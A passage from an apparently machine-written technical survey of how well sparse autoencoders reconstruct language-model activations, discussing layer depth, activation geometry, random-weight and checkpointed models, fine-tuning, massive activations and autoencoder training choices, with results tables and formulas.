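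Matching layers by relative depth can also change a comparison between models. In the previous section, Pythia 160M had a relative error of 0.44 at layer 4 and 0.33 at layer 8, compared with 0.34 at layer 3 of Pythia 70M. Layer 3 of Pythia 70M, which has 6 layers, corresponds to layer 6 of Pythia 160M, which has 12. If the error falls steadily between layers 4 and 8, it would be about 0.39 at layer 6, so the larger model would be harder to reconstruct. If the numbering starts from zero, the matching layer is 7 and the estimate is 0.36. An ambiguity of one layer is a sixth of the depth of Pythia 70M, but only about 1% of the depth of Llama 3.3 70B.

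Two models at the same relative depth may be at different stages of processing. Massive activations appear in the second of 32 layers in Llama 2 7B, while in Pythia 160M the dominant direction they create accounts for only 59% of the variance a quarter of the way through the model and 93% one layer later. Comparing total FVU at 25% depth would therefore mean comparing a model in which the effect is already established with one in which it is still growing. Some early steps may also take a fixed number of layers regardless of the model's depth. In the small model trained on artificial sentences, each of the first two layers computed one level of the sentence's structure.

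Comparing two models at several depths gives much stronger evidence than comparing them at one. If one model scores higher at every depth, with the same autoencoder recipe and metric, the choice of layer can't explain the difference. If each model scores higher at some depths, which one is easier to reconstruct depends on the layer.

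## Does the shape of the activation distribution explain the differences?

The shape of the activation distribution probably explains part of the differences. In two Gemma 2 models, widening an SAE's dictionary helps least at layers where the activations vary in many directions and lie on a sharply curved surface. Experiments on artificial data show that both properties can make reconstruction harder. However, this evidence is mostly about differences between layers and covers only one family of language models.

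### Dimension and curvature

A sheet of paper sits in three-dimensional space, but a point on it can move in only two independent directions, even if the sheet is rolled up. Similarly, an activation vector with 2,304 entries may vary in only about twenty independent ways around any given token. The number of independent ways is the intrinsic dimension, written d_int to distinguish it from the activation dimension d. A manifold is a smooth surface of any dimension, and its curvature is how quickly it bends away from a flat sheet laid against it.

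In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) estimated both properties from samples of activations. For intrinsic dimension, they compared the distances from each activation to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In many dimensions, nearly all the volume of a ball is close to its edge, so the two distances tend to be almost equal. On an evenly sampled surface, the natural logarithm of the larger distance divided by the smaller averages 1/d_int. An average of 0.5 indicates two dimensions, and 0.05 indicates twenty.

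To measure curvature, they fitted a flat patch to the 30 nearest neighbours of each activation, using the neighbours' leading principal components, as many as the estimated intrinsic dimension. They recorded the share of the neighbours' variance outside the patch, then repeated the calculation with 200 neighbours. On a curved surface, this share rises because a larger neighbourhood bends further away from a flat patch. Their main measure of curvature is the average rise from 30 to 200 neighbours.

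They also measured how much the best-fitting patch tilts between neighbouring activations and how much the intrinsic dimension varies within a neighbourhood.

### Why a curved surface needs a wide dictionary

A simple argument links dimension and curvature to the scaling law for dictionary width. Suppose the activations lie on a surface with d_int dimensions, and an SAE covers it with n flat patches. Each patch needs several features, but this changes the required width only by a constant factor.

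A patch of radius r covers an amount of surface proportional to r^(d_int). For n patches to cover the whole surface, the radius has to be

r ∝ n^(−1/d_int)

At distance r from the point where it touches, a flat patch is about ½κr² away from a surface with curvature κ. On a circle of radius R, for example, κ is 1/R and the exact gap is R − √(R² − r²), which is close to r²/2R when r is small. The squared error is therefore

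error ∝ κ²r⁴ ∝ κ² n^(−4/d_int)

The width exponent is 4/d_int, so halving the error takes a dictionary 2^(d_int/4) times as wide. That is twice the width when d_int is 4 and 32 times the width when it is 20. Doubling the curvature makes the error four times as large at every width but doesn't change the exponent.

The error in this formula still goes to zero as the dictionary widens, so a permanent floor needs a further argument. Zaher and colleagues offer one for small k. A surface with d_int dimensions can bend into as many as d_int(d_int + 1)/2 additional directions. A 15-dimensional surface can therefore occupy up to 135 directions, more than 50 active features can span. But an SAE doesn't have to span them all at once, because it can use different features in different regions, and smaller regions bend less. Gao and colleagues noted that with an unlimited dictionary, one active feature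 could reconstruct any activation, which includes activations on a curved surface.

A floor could still arise if the encoder fails to choose the best features, if training ends too early, or if some components vary in very many directions. With 200 dimensions, halving the error would require a dictionary 2^50 times as wide, and no experiment could distinguish such a slow decline from a floor. In their conclusion, Zaher and colleagues claim more cautiously that a wider dictionary reduces the remaining error only slowly over the widths that researchers can train.

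### Sixty-eight layers of Gemma 2

To test the link on real activations, Zaher and colleagues used all 844 residual-stream SAEs in the Gemma Scope collection, which covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. At each layer, they estimated the shape from 50,000 activations and measured NMSE on another 50,000 from different documents. They discarded the longest and shortest 5% of activations before estimating the shape, and the 5% of tokens with the highest and lowest errors before averaging the NMSE. This limits the influence of massive activations.

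Most layers have SAEs of only two widths that appear throughout the model: about 16,000 and 65,000 features for 2B, and 16,000 and 128,000 for 9B. The width exponent for such a layer is essentially the slope between two points,

α = ln(L_narrow / L_wide) / ln(n_wide / n_narrow)

where the L's are the errors at the same sparsity. If a dictionary eight times as wide has 31% less error, α is about 0.18. One advantage of using the exponent is that multiplying all the errors at a layer by a constant doesn't change it. It therefore doesn't matter much that NMSE leaves the mean activation in the denominator.

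At k = 50, the exponent is high in the earliest layers, falls in the middle of the model, and peaks again about five sixths of the way through. That peak is within about 0.03 of the value Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4 at the same relative depth. Intrinsic dimension is highest in the middle layers, while curvature rises through the early layers and then stays high.

More curved layers have lower exponents. Curvature alone accounts for 93% of the variation in the exponent between layers of the 9B model and 98% in the 2B model, compared with 81% and 88% for intrinsic dimension alone. When Zaher and colleagues left out one layer at a time and predicted its exponent from the others, R² was 0.87 for 9B and 0.98 for 2B.

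Predicting one missing layer is fairly easy because the layers on either side are so similar to it. A harder test held out blocks of 6 to 11 adjacent layers and also removed the layers next to each block from the fitting data. This test compared the shape measures with formulas that use only a layer's depth. The table gives the R² for each. A negative R² means the predictions were worse than always predicting the average exponent.

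| Predictor | 2B, fitted layers | 2B, held-out blocks | 9B, fitted layers | 9B, held-out blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, straight line | 0.47 | −1.05 | 0.40 | −1.81 |
| Depth, cubic formula | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Depth, flexible curve (spline) | 0.99 | −1.16 | 0.99 | −0.86 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Intrinsic dimension and curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

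The flexible depth curve fits the known layers best but fails on the held-out blocks. Intrinsic dimension and curvature together predict those blocks well. The result also holds for other values of k and for error measured on a different text collection.

This test is harder for the depth formulas, though, because they have to extend a curve to layers they weren't fitted on, while the other predictors use shape measurements from those layers. Zaher and colleagues also tried using the shape measures to predict what the flexible depth curve left unexplained, and using depth to predict what the shape measures left unexplained. Neither worked in either model. The depth curve leaves only 1.5% of the variation unexplained in 2B and 0.8% in 9B, so there was almost nothing left for the shape measures to predict. With so few layers, it's hard to tell whether shape controls the exponent or whether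 both follow something else that changes gradually with depth.

### Why curvature predicts the exponent

Under the patch formula, curvature should affect the amount of error but not the exponent. Curvature's success in Gemma probably comes from an error floor, or from error that behaves like a floor over the available widths.

Three layers in each model have enough dictionary widths to fit the scaling law with a floor. In the 2B model, the exponent for the reducible error is between 0.38 and 0.40 at all three layers. The simple slope, which ignores the floor, falls from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature rises.

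A floor can make two layers appear to scale very differently even when their reducible errors shrink at the same rate. Suppose the true exponent is 0.39 for both, so a dictionary four times as wide removes 42% of the reducible error. If the floor is half as large as the reducible error at the narrower width, the total error falls by 28% and the simple slope is 0.24. If the floor is twice as large, the total error falls by only 14% and the slope is 0.11.

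In both models, the layers with higher estimated floors also have higher curvature and intrinsic dimension. But with only three layers per model, the orders would match in both models by chance about one time in 36.

Insufficient training could also look like a floor. Google trained the Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 features on 4 billion tokens and those with 128,000 features on 8 billion. For GPT-4 SAEs, the number of tokens needed to converge grows roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of features. At that rate, if 4 billion tokens were enough for the narrower SAEs, the wider ones would need about 15 billion. At the first two layers of Gemma 2 9B, the wider SAE has a higher error than the narrower one at k = 50. The wider SAE could include every feature of the narrower one, so its higher error points to a training problem.

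Zaher and colleagues accept that the training schedule affects the size of the exponents, but argue that it doesn't affect their main result, which is only about whether shape predicts the differences between layers, whatever the schedule. But the schedule could still partly explain why shape predicts them. SAEs for more complex layers may need more tokens, in which case part of the apparent effect of shape on the floor would come from training.

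### Artificial surfaces with known shapes

Curvature and intrinsic dimension are correlated across Gemma's layers, so Zaher and colleagues created 150 artificial surfaces to vary the two independently. Each surface starts as a flat region with 4 to 16 dimensions inside a 128-dimensional space. Adding 256 random waves bends the region, and the height of the waves controls the curvature. Thirteen surfaces have no waves and remain flat. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 at five widths from 256 to 4,096 features, using the same stopping rule throughout.

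| R² for predicting | Dimension and curvature | Dimension alone | Curvature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast error falls with width | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Error at 4,096 features | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

Dimension mostly determines how fast the error falls as the SAEs get wider, while curvature has the larger effect on how much error remains at the greatest width. The SAEs reconstruct the flat surfaces almost perfectly, with an NMSE below 0.00002.

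The table covers the 113 curved surfaces with at least seven dimensions. A six-dimensional surface can bend into at most 21 additional directions, so 32 active features can span all 27 directions, and curvature doesn't force the SAE to leave anything out.

This experiment is the best evidence that shape can affect reconstruction, because training was the same for every surface and no language model was involved. But the patch formula also predicts these results without an error floor. In that formula, dimension sets how fast error falls as the dictionary grows, and curvature multiplies the error at every dictionary size. A high error at 4,096 features therefore doesn't show that some error would remain with an unlimited dictionary.

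The flat surfaces were also easy to reconstruct because they have at most 16 dimensions and the SAE can use 32 features. This may not apply to language models. A flat distribution with many more dimensions than active features can be very hard to reconstruct, as Gao and colleagues found with random noise.

### Does the relationship carry over between models?

Zaher and colleagues also fitted the relationship between shape and exponent on one Gemma 2 model and used it to predict the exponents in the other. This is the most direct evidence here about differences between models. The last column shows the best R² the same kind of formula could achieve if fitted directly to the second model.

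| Fitted on | Tested on | Curvature alone | Curvature and dimension | Best possible with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | 0.920 | 0.933 | 0.935 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B | 0.970 | 0.985 | 0.988 |

The predictions are almost as good as a direct fit, so layers with similarly shaped activation distributions have similar exponents in both models. If one model's exponents had been consistently higher for a reason unrelated to shape, the predictions would have been off by a constant amount and R² would have been lower.

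However, these two models are closely related, and their SAEs share a developer and a recipe. The models also seem about equally hard to reconstruct. Their content FVUs were 0.208 and 0.217 in Delisle and Tan's middle-layer comparison, which leaves little difference for shape to explain. This test doesn't show whether the same relationship would hold for Llama or Qwen.

The test also predicts only how quickly error falls with width, not how large the error is. Suppose two language models have the same exponent of 0.18, but their errors with a narrow dictionary are 0.1 and 0.3. Making the dictionary eight times as wide lowers these to about 0.07 and 0.21, so the second model's error is still three times as large as the first's.

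Within each model, Zaher and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the error on width, sparsity and all four shape measures. The held-out R² was 0.90 for 2B and 0.93 for 9B. But width and sparsity alone could account for much of that, so these figures don't show how much shape adds.

### Curved features inside an activation

Treating all of a layer's activations as one surface is a simplification, because an activation probably combines many features, some of which may be curved. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that activations for days of the week, colours and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B form smooth curves or surfaces. Moving an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday" changed the model's predictions smoothly, so these shapes seem to affect the model's computation.

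If an activation is a sum of points on several surfaces, an SAE can cover each surface separately. Two independent two-dimensional surfaces combine into a four-dimensional one. The patch formula gives a width exponent of 1 for the combined surface but 2 for each surface separately, so error falls much faster with width when the SAE covers them separately. This may help explain why the floor-corrected exponents in Gemma 2 2B, 0.38 to 0.40, are higher than the single-surface formula predicts. At the six layers with enough widths to estimate a floor, d_int is about 15 to 26, for which the formula gives exponents of only 0.15 to 0.27.

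An SAE with a limited dictionary has to divide it between common curved features and rare ones. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, modelled this choice. Suppose feature i appears on a fraction p_i of tokens and the SAE gives it m_i dictionary entries. The SAE should then minimise

Σ p_i L(m_i), with Σ m_i = n

where L is the loss on one feature. They assumed that p_i falls with the feature's rank as i^(−(1+a)) and that L falls as m^(−b). At the best allocation, an extra entry reduces the loss by the same amount wherever it goes, so m_i is proportional to p_i^(1/(1+b)).

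If b is greater than a, the total loss falls as n^(−a), and the number of features covered grows in proportion to dictionary size. If b is less than a, new entries keep going to common curved features, so the loss falls as n^(−b) and the number of features covered grows more slowly than the dictionary. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million entries covered only 3 million features because nearly all the other entries went to a single common curved feature.

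Whether this happens in practice depends on the kind of curve. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, the loss was still falling at 10,000 entries. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped improving at about two entries per dimension, one for each of its two directions. These entries can reconstruct any point in the space the sphere occupies, so the SAE doesn't need to divide the surface into patches. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic, because features in real models vary in strength. They leave open whether curved features take up much of the dictionary in real SAEs.

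The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues tested on Llama fall somewhere in between. Adding features kept improving reconstruction well beyond the number of dimensions a curve occupies, even though the same three features could in principle represent every point on a curve that occupies three dimensions. For calendar years, some features respond to the last digit, and so repeat every ten years, while others respond to the decade. Bhalla and colleagues call this overlapping, partly redundant arrangement "dilution".

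Dilution could make some models harder to reconstruct at a fixed k, because using extra features for one concept leaves fewer for the rest of the activation. But Bhalla and colleagues studied one layer of one model and included only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. They showed that an SAE can split up a curved concept and still score well, but they did not show how much the score would improve if it did not split the concept.

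If the shape of the activation distribution makes some models harder for standard SAEs to reconstruct, another autoencoder design might reduce the difference. In *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) combined an SAE with a variational autoencoder, which adds random noise to the code. They designed the hybrid for data spread over several surfaces and report that it needs fewer active features while reconstructing at least as accurately, including on language model activations.

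### Could missing rare features explain the same results?

A rival explanation needs no curved surfaces. Activations may contain a very large number of rare features, each with its own straight direction, and the dictionary may simply be too small to include them all. In the simplest version of Michaud and colleagues' model, every feature is either on or off, and the SAE learns the n most common ones. The error from the missing features is then

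Σ_(i>n) i^(−(1+a)) ∝ n^(−a)

This is also a power law in dictionary width, but its exponent depends only on how quickly features become rarer. A model with many rare features would be harder to reconstruct even if its activations had no curvature.

The shape measurements in Gemma could fit this explanation too. If all features are straight and vary in strength, each active feature adds one independent way for the activation to vary, so intrinsic dimension would reflect the number of features active at once. The curvature measure could also rise even if the surface isn't curved, because a larger neighbourhood includes tokens with different active features, whose directions lie outside the original patch.

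The number of neighbours can have a similar effect. Thirty neighbours can differ from the central activation in at most 30 independent directions, so a patch with 20 directions must contain at least two thirds of their variance. With 200 neighbours, the guaranteed share is only a tenth. The variance outside the patch can therefore rise as neighbours are added, only because the activations vary in more than 20 directions. The experiment on artificial surfaces doesn't rule this out, because its regressions use the wave height that the researchers set, not curvature estimated from the points.

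The directions of entries in real dictionaries are some evidence against one form of the curved-feature explanation. If thousands of entries covered a simple loop, neighbouring entries would point in almost the same direction. Michaud and colleagues found few such pairs in SAEs for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, and in the SAE they examined most closely, at least one entry in each pair was never active. But this test reveals little about surfaces with many dimensions. If 262,000 patches covered a 20-dimensional surface, each would still have about half the radius of a single patch covering the whole surface, so neighbouring entries could point in quite different directions.

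Direct estimates of how quickly features become rarer are also uncertain. In two Gemma Scope SAEs, feature frequency falls with rank with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74. Michaud and colleagues take these as rough estimates of a, but in their formula the exponent is 1 + a, so a would be negative. They also give a speculative estimate of 0.07 to 0.34, based on how language models' prediction loss falls with model size. Both this range and the patch formula's 0.15 to 0.27 overlap with the simple slopes of 0.12 to 0.23 at the three Gemma 2 2B layers, so the size of the exponent doesn't favour either explanation.

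## How does the language model's own training affect reconstruction?

An SAE can reconstruct the activations of an untrained language model fairly well. Training adds information about context to the activations, which probably makes them harder to reconstruct. It also creates massive activations, which can make the total score look much better.

### Models with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, comparing five versions of each model. Every SAE used TopK with k = 32 and n = 64d and was trained on 100 million tokens.

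| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | trained | random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Re-randomised throughout | random, with the trained mean and variance | random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Step 0 | Pythia's values before training | Pythia's values before training |
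| Control | new random noise every time a token appears | trained |

The three random versions generally scored much closer to the trained model than to the control on explained variance and average cosine, and the control often scored far lower. The results were similar when Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on a billion tokens for two of the models, and when they varied the dictionary width and k on Pythia 160M. Splice cost is not useful for this comparison because a random model predicts text badly with or without an SAE.

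The re-randomised models resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 models did. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because re-randomising preserves the overall size of each trained weight matrix, which may differ greatly from its size before training.

Trained and random models could have similar explained variance and still differ greatly in how hard they are to reconstruct. Delisle and Tan found that PC1 holds about 93% of the variance in the middle of Pythia 160M but never more than about 5% in randomly initialised copies. If an SAE has an FVE of 0.98 on both and reconstructs PC1 perfectly, the content FVU (the unexplained fraction of variance outside PC1) is 0.02/0.07, or 0.29, for the trained model and 0.02/0.95, or 0.02, for the random one. The true gap may be much smaller, because the cosine scores, which give no extra weight to tokens with massive activations, were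 also similar.

### Why an untrained network is still reconstructable

One explanation is that the structure comes from the input and survives the random layers. Suppose an input vector is x = Dz, where D is a dictionary and z has only a few non-zero entries. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

When a layer multiplies an input Dz by a weight matrix W, the output has the same sparse code z with a new dictionary, WD, so an SAE can still describe it with a few features. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, but in a small simulation by Heap and colleagues, the sparse structure was still visible after the data passed through a random network with one nonlinear step.

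Even random embeddings have this kind of structure, because a token gets the same vector every time it appears. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. A dictionary with n = 64d has 49,152 entries for Pythia 160M and 262,144 for Pythia 6.9B, so the SAE has room for roughly one feature per token, or several in the larger models.

Many features in random models do seem to be of this kind. In the step-0 version of Pythia 6.9B, one feature responds to the word "trainers" in passages about tennis coaching, medical simulators and running shoes. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increases with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract ideas, whereas features in the random models stay tied to one or a few tokens. The control's low scores also support this explanation, since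 its tokens have no consistent vectors.

Random networks may also create structure that wasn't in the input. Heap and colleagues generated artificial data from 512 sparse features in 256 dimensions, then passed both this data and random noise through an untrained two-layer network. Before the network, an SAE needed a much less sparse code to explain the same amount of variance in the noise as in the structured data. After the network, the difference was small.

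This second effect is probably not the main one in full-sized models. If the layers were making noise easier to reconstruct, reconstruction error in the control should have decreased from layer to layer, but it tended to increase. Because the control's layers had trained weights, the test isn't decisive, and Heap and colleagues leave the question open.

A high reconstruction score is weak evidence that a subject model has learned anything, because an SAE can score well by recognising words that recur in the text. For the same reason, if an SAE scores lower on one trained model than on another, the first model hasn't necessarily learned less. To find out how much of a score depends on learning, researchers would need to compare each model with a copy that has random weights, as Heap and colleagues recommend.

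### Successive checkpoints of one model

Comparing a trained model with a random one leaves out what happens during training. The developers of Pythia saved 154 checkpoints, copies of the model's weights at different points in training. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a series of SAEs on checkpoints of Pythia and of a GPT-2 replication. They started each SAE from the weights of the previous one so they could follow a feature through training.

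Features for single tokens were present from the start, while features for broader concepts formed gradually. To measure this, Xu and colleagues took the 25 tokens that activated a feature most strongly at the final checkpoint and calculated how similar the activations for those tokens were at each earlier checkpoint, compared with randomly chosen activations. The similarity was high from the beginning for single-token features, but for concept features it started low, rose and then levelled off.

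Some single-token features also became more specific. One feature in Pythia 410M initially responded to "firm" in phrases such as "a firm threat" and "landscape design firm". By the end of training, its strongest responses were all to the business meaning.

These changes probably make activations harder to reconstruct with a fixed number of features. Before training, one feature can represent "firm" wherever it appears. As training proceeds, the activation for "firm" comes to depend on its meaning and the surrounding text, so the SAE needs more features to describe it.

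The SAE scores from this series aren't a clean test of that prediction, because the training setup changed between checkpoints. For Pythia 410M, Xu and colleagues trained the first SAE on 300 million tokens, each of the next four on 5 million and the rest on 15 million. They also used a penalty to encourage sparsity, so the number of active features can differ between checkpoints. At the final checkpoint, an SAE from the series still behaved much like one trained from scratch.

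If one SAE were used for every checkpoint, a low score early in training might only mean that the features had since changed. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tried this approach on the unembedding weights of Pythia 160M, which convert the last activation into a score for each possible next token. An SAE trained on the final weights failed on early checkpoints. Separate SAEs could reconstruct each checkpoint but needed many more active features. The experiment used weights, but the same problem could arise with activations. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) instead uses crosscoders to follow representations through pretraining.

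Massive activations also grow during pretraining. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) measured the largest value in the residual stream at 56 checkpoints of a Pythia 410M model. Averaged over layers, it rose from 8.7 to 320. Growth this large could raise total FVE during pretraining even if ordinary tokens became harder to reconstruct.

But more training doesn't always produce larger massive activations. Sun and colleagues found that the largest value in a 7B model was 3,818 when they trained it on 100 billion tokens, but 1,848 when they trained it on 200 billion. Total FVE might therefore rise and later fall during training for reasons unrelated to most of the text.

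### Fine-tuned versions of a model

Researchers usually test fine-tuned models with an autoencoder trained before the fine-tuning. A lower score may mean that this autoencoder is out of date, even if a new one could reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations just as well.

In the Llama Scope test described earlier, SAEs trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B worked about as well on the chat version, except at the last layer. The test measured prediction loss and the number of active features but not FVE, which could have changed more.

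Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested the four released NLAs on fine-tuned versions of their subject models without retraining the NLAs. For each NLA, they used 20 versions trained to conceal a secret word. The fine-tuning was light and used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. They recorded activations at four positions in each of ten neutral prompts and ten prompts designed to extract the word.

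They also measured how far fine-tuning moved each activation. This activation shift is the squared distance between the original and fine-tuned activations for the same token, divided by the original model's variance on neutral prompts. A shift of 1 means fine-tuning moved the activation about as far as activations on neutral prompts typically are from their mean.

| Subject model | Median shift, neutral prompts | Mean change in FVE, neutral prompts | Median shift, secret-word prompts | Mean change in FVE, secret-word prompts |
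|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.088 | +0.091 | 0.300 | +0.101 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.097 | +0.045 | 0.263 | −0.019 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.101 | +0.048 | 0.516 | −0.045 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.177 | −0.075 | 0.720 | −0.309 |

Three of the four NLAs lost little or no FVE. The Gemma models' small losses on secret-word prompts weren't statistically significant for any version. Llama's losses were statistically significant for all 20 versions and ranged from 0.24 to 0.39 on the secret-word prompts. Llama started from a higher score, so its FVE still stayed close to that of the original Qwen model.

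Larger shifts explain only part of Llama's loss. Its NLA also lost more FVE per unit of shift, about 0.28, compared with 0.08 to 0.10 for the Gemma models and no loss for Qwen. An NLA that kept reconstructing the original activation after fine-tuning would lose about 1 per unit, provided that the shift was unrelated to its existing error. By that standard, even Llama's NLA captured most of the change.

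Qwen's FVE could have risen even if the NLA became no more accurate relative to the variance it had to reconstruct, because FVE is still measured against the original model's variance. For example, if fine-tuning reduced the variance by 30%, an NLA that left 30% of the model's variance unexplained both before and after fine-tuning would go from an FVE of 0.70 to 0.79. That gain is about the size of Qwen's, but the experiment doesn't show that reduced variance caused it.

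The original NLA transferred so poorly to Qwen2.5-Coder 7B that it was no longer usable. The model's developers had continued pretraining the base model on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code, and then repeated the instruction training. By contrast, FVE didn't change significantly for a Qwen model fine-tuned for a more conversational tone, or for three fine-tuned to give harmful advice. The limit for transfer therefore lies somewhere between light fine-tuning and trillions of tokens of further pretraining.

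### Design choices that change the activations

Two language models can predict text equally well but have massive activations of very different sizes. Sun and colleagues showed this by training Llama-style 7B models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design or training at a time. Perplexity in the table measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Change from the standard model | Perplexity | Largest activation value |
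|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| Normalise each block's output as well as its input | 9.8 | 520 |
| Normalise block outputs but, at the input, only the vectors that attention compares | 10.0 | 92 |
| Replace normalisation with a function that limits each entry separately | 10.0 | 153 |
| Add an attention gate that depends on the current activation, one per head | 10.1 | 186 |
| Add a fixed attention gate, one per head | 10.1 | 1,884 |
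| Remove weight decay | 10.4 | 12,275 |
| Change AdamW's β₂ from 0.95 to 0.999 | 10.7 | 1,855 |
| Train only on predictions after the first 1,024 positions | 10.1 | 38,470 |

The placement of normalisation matters because the standard design rescales each block's input but not its output, so a single block can add an enormous value to the residual stream. Normalising the output limits how much any block can add.

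An attention gate multiplies a head's output by a number that can be close to zero. If the number depends on the current activation, the gate can turn the head off when its output isn't useful. The head then has less need for an attention sink, and the model has less need for the massive activations that help create one. A fixed gate uses the same number whatever the text, which may be why it reduced massive activations much less.

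Gates also reduced massive activations in other experiments, although the size of the effect varied. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* found a maximum value of 17,536 in the ordinary Pythia 410M model and 378 in a gated version. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) tested small models, in which a gate cut the average largest value from 74.9 to 36.2 but hardly changed attention sinks.

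The optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights during training, has a less predictable effect. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, and removing it more than tripled the largest activation. In AdamW, a standard optimiser, the β₂ setting controls how quickly the size of past gradients stops affecting updates. Both raising and lowering β₂ from 0.95 reduced the largest activation.

### From a design choice to a reconstruction score

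Sun and colleagues measured the effect of these choices on massive activations. The effect on the PC1 share is an inference, which a rough calculation can illustrate. Suppose each passage has 128 tokens and only the first has a massive activation. Suppose also that the other activations have a variance of 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions, and that the largest value is the distance between the two groups. In the standard model, the massive activations add

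(1/128) × (127/128) × 3,818² ≈ 113,000

to a variance of 4,096, which gives a PC1 share of about 96%. With the activation-dependent gate, they add only about 270, for a share of 6%.

By the formula for FVU, if an SAE reconstructs PC1 perfectly but leaves a quarter of the content variance unexplained in both models, its total FVE is 0.99 on the standard model and about 0.77 on the gated one. Delisle and Tan's DINOv2 experiment produced a similar change in an image model, but the size of the effect in the table's language models is still an estimate.

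The Gemma 2 models fit this account. They normalise the output of each block, and they had the two lowest PC1 shares and the two highest total FVUs of the nine models in Delisle and Tan's comparison. But they differ from the other models in many ways besides normalisation.

Preventing massive activations could also improve content FVU. For example, a gated version of Qwen 2.5 7B might show an improvement like the one from bypass, but this too is an inference. NLA scores should change less because of the rescaling.

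Heap and colleagues compared trained and step-0 Pythia models using the same SAE recipe, so only the subject model's training changed. However, a fully trained model differs from an untrained one much more than two finished language models differ from each other. Sun and colleagues compared finished models that differ in one training choice, but they measured perplexity, attention sinks and activation size, not reconstruction.

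## How much depends on how the autoencoder is trained?

Training choices can change an autoencoder's FVE by more than the gaps between most subject models. Chaudhry and colleagues trained two kinds of SAE on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with the same dictionary width and about 32 active features per token. One explained 51% of the variance and the other 20%. By comparison, the SAEs for Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 in the SharedSAE experiment differed by 6 percentage points.

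Those two Llama SAEs clearly use different designs. It is harder to notice when the same training recipe suits some subject models better than others, because the reported settings are identical.

### Features that never become active

A dead feature is a dictionary entry that isn't active on any token. With ReLU, a feature whose input is always negative outputs zero. Small changes to its weights leave the output at zero, so training has no signal to improve it. With TopK, the same happens to a feature that never ranks among the k largest. Researchers usually reset dead features during training or add an auxiliary loss that trains them to reconstruct whatever the live features missed.

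Chaudhry and colleagues used neither remedy, so their results show how much the problem can vary between subject models. With TopK and k = 32, 14% of features were dead on Pythia 70M, where FVE was 0.760, and 88% were dead on Llama 3.1 8B, where FVE was 0.505.

The scaling law that Gao and colleagues fitted on GPT-4 gives a rough idea of how much the dead features matter. For a dictionary of 131,072 features, the width used on Llama, it gives a reducible error of 0.220 and a floor of 0.199 at k = 32. If 88% of the features are dead, the SAE has 8.3 times fewer to work with, and the total FVU becomes

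0.220 × 8.3^0.163 + 0.199 = 0.51

instead of 0.42. FVE falls by 0.09, a little over a third of the gap between the two subject models. By the same formula, Pythia's dead features cost less than 0.01. The estimate assumes that the scaling law for GPT-4 applies to Llama and that the live features are as good as those in a fully trained narrower dictionary.

### The rule that keeps the code sparse

The second design that Chaudhry and colleagues tested, the adaptive elastic net, penalises feature values instead of keeping the k largest. The penalty is light for features that are usually strongly active and heavy for the rest. A small extra penalty on squared values makes training more stable.

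| Subject model | Active features (about) | FVE, TopK | FVE, elastic net | Dead features, TopK | Dead features, elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 16 | 0.680 | 0.632 | 2% | 7% |
| Pythia 70M | 32 | 0.760 | 0.719 | 14% | 1% |
| Pythia 70M | 128 | 0.904 | 0.854 | 12% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0.505 | 0.199 | 88% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 0.580 | 0.400 | 80% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 0.656 | 0.469 | 80% | 39% |

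With 32 active features, Pythia leads Llama by 0.26 under TopK and by 0.52 under the elastic net, so switching from TopK to the elastic net doubles the apparent gap. The elastic net has fewer dead features on Llama than TopK at every sparsity but reconstructs worse, so having few dead features does not guarantee a good score.

The loss may be larger on Llama because Chaudhry and colleagues tuned most of the elastic net's settings on Pythia. On Llama they adjusted only the main penalty, to reach the intended number of active features. They reached that number, but this doesn't show that the other settings were close to the best for reconstruction.

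Any penalty on feature values also causes shrinkage. Suppose an SAE has an FVE of F, and a penalty then makes the part it explains too small by a fraction s. This adds s²F to the unexplained variance, so the new score is

FVE = F(1 − s²)

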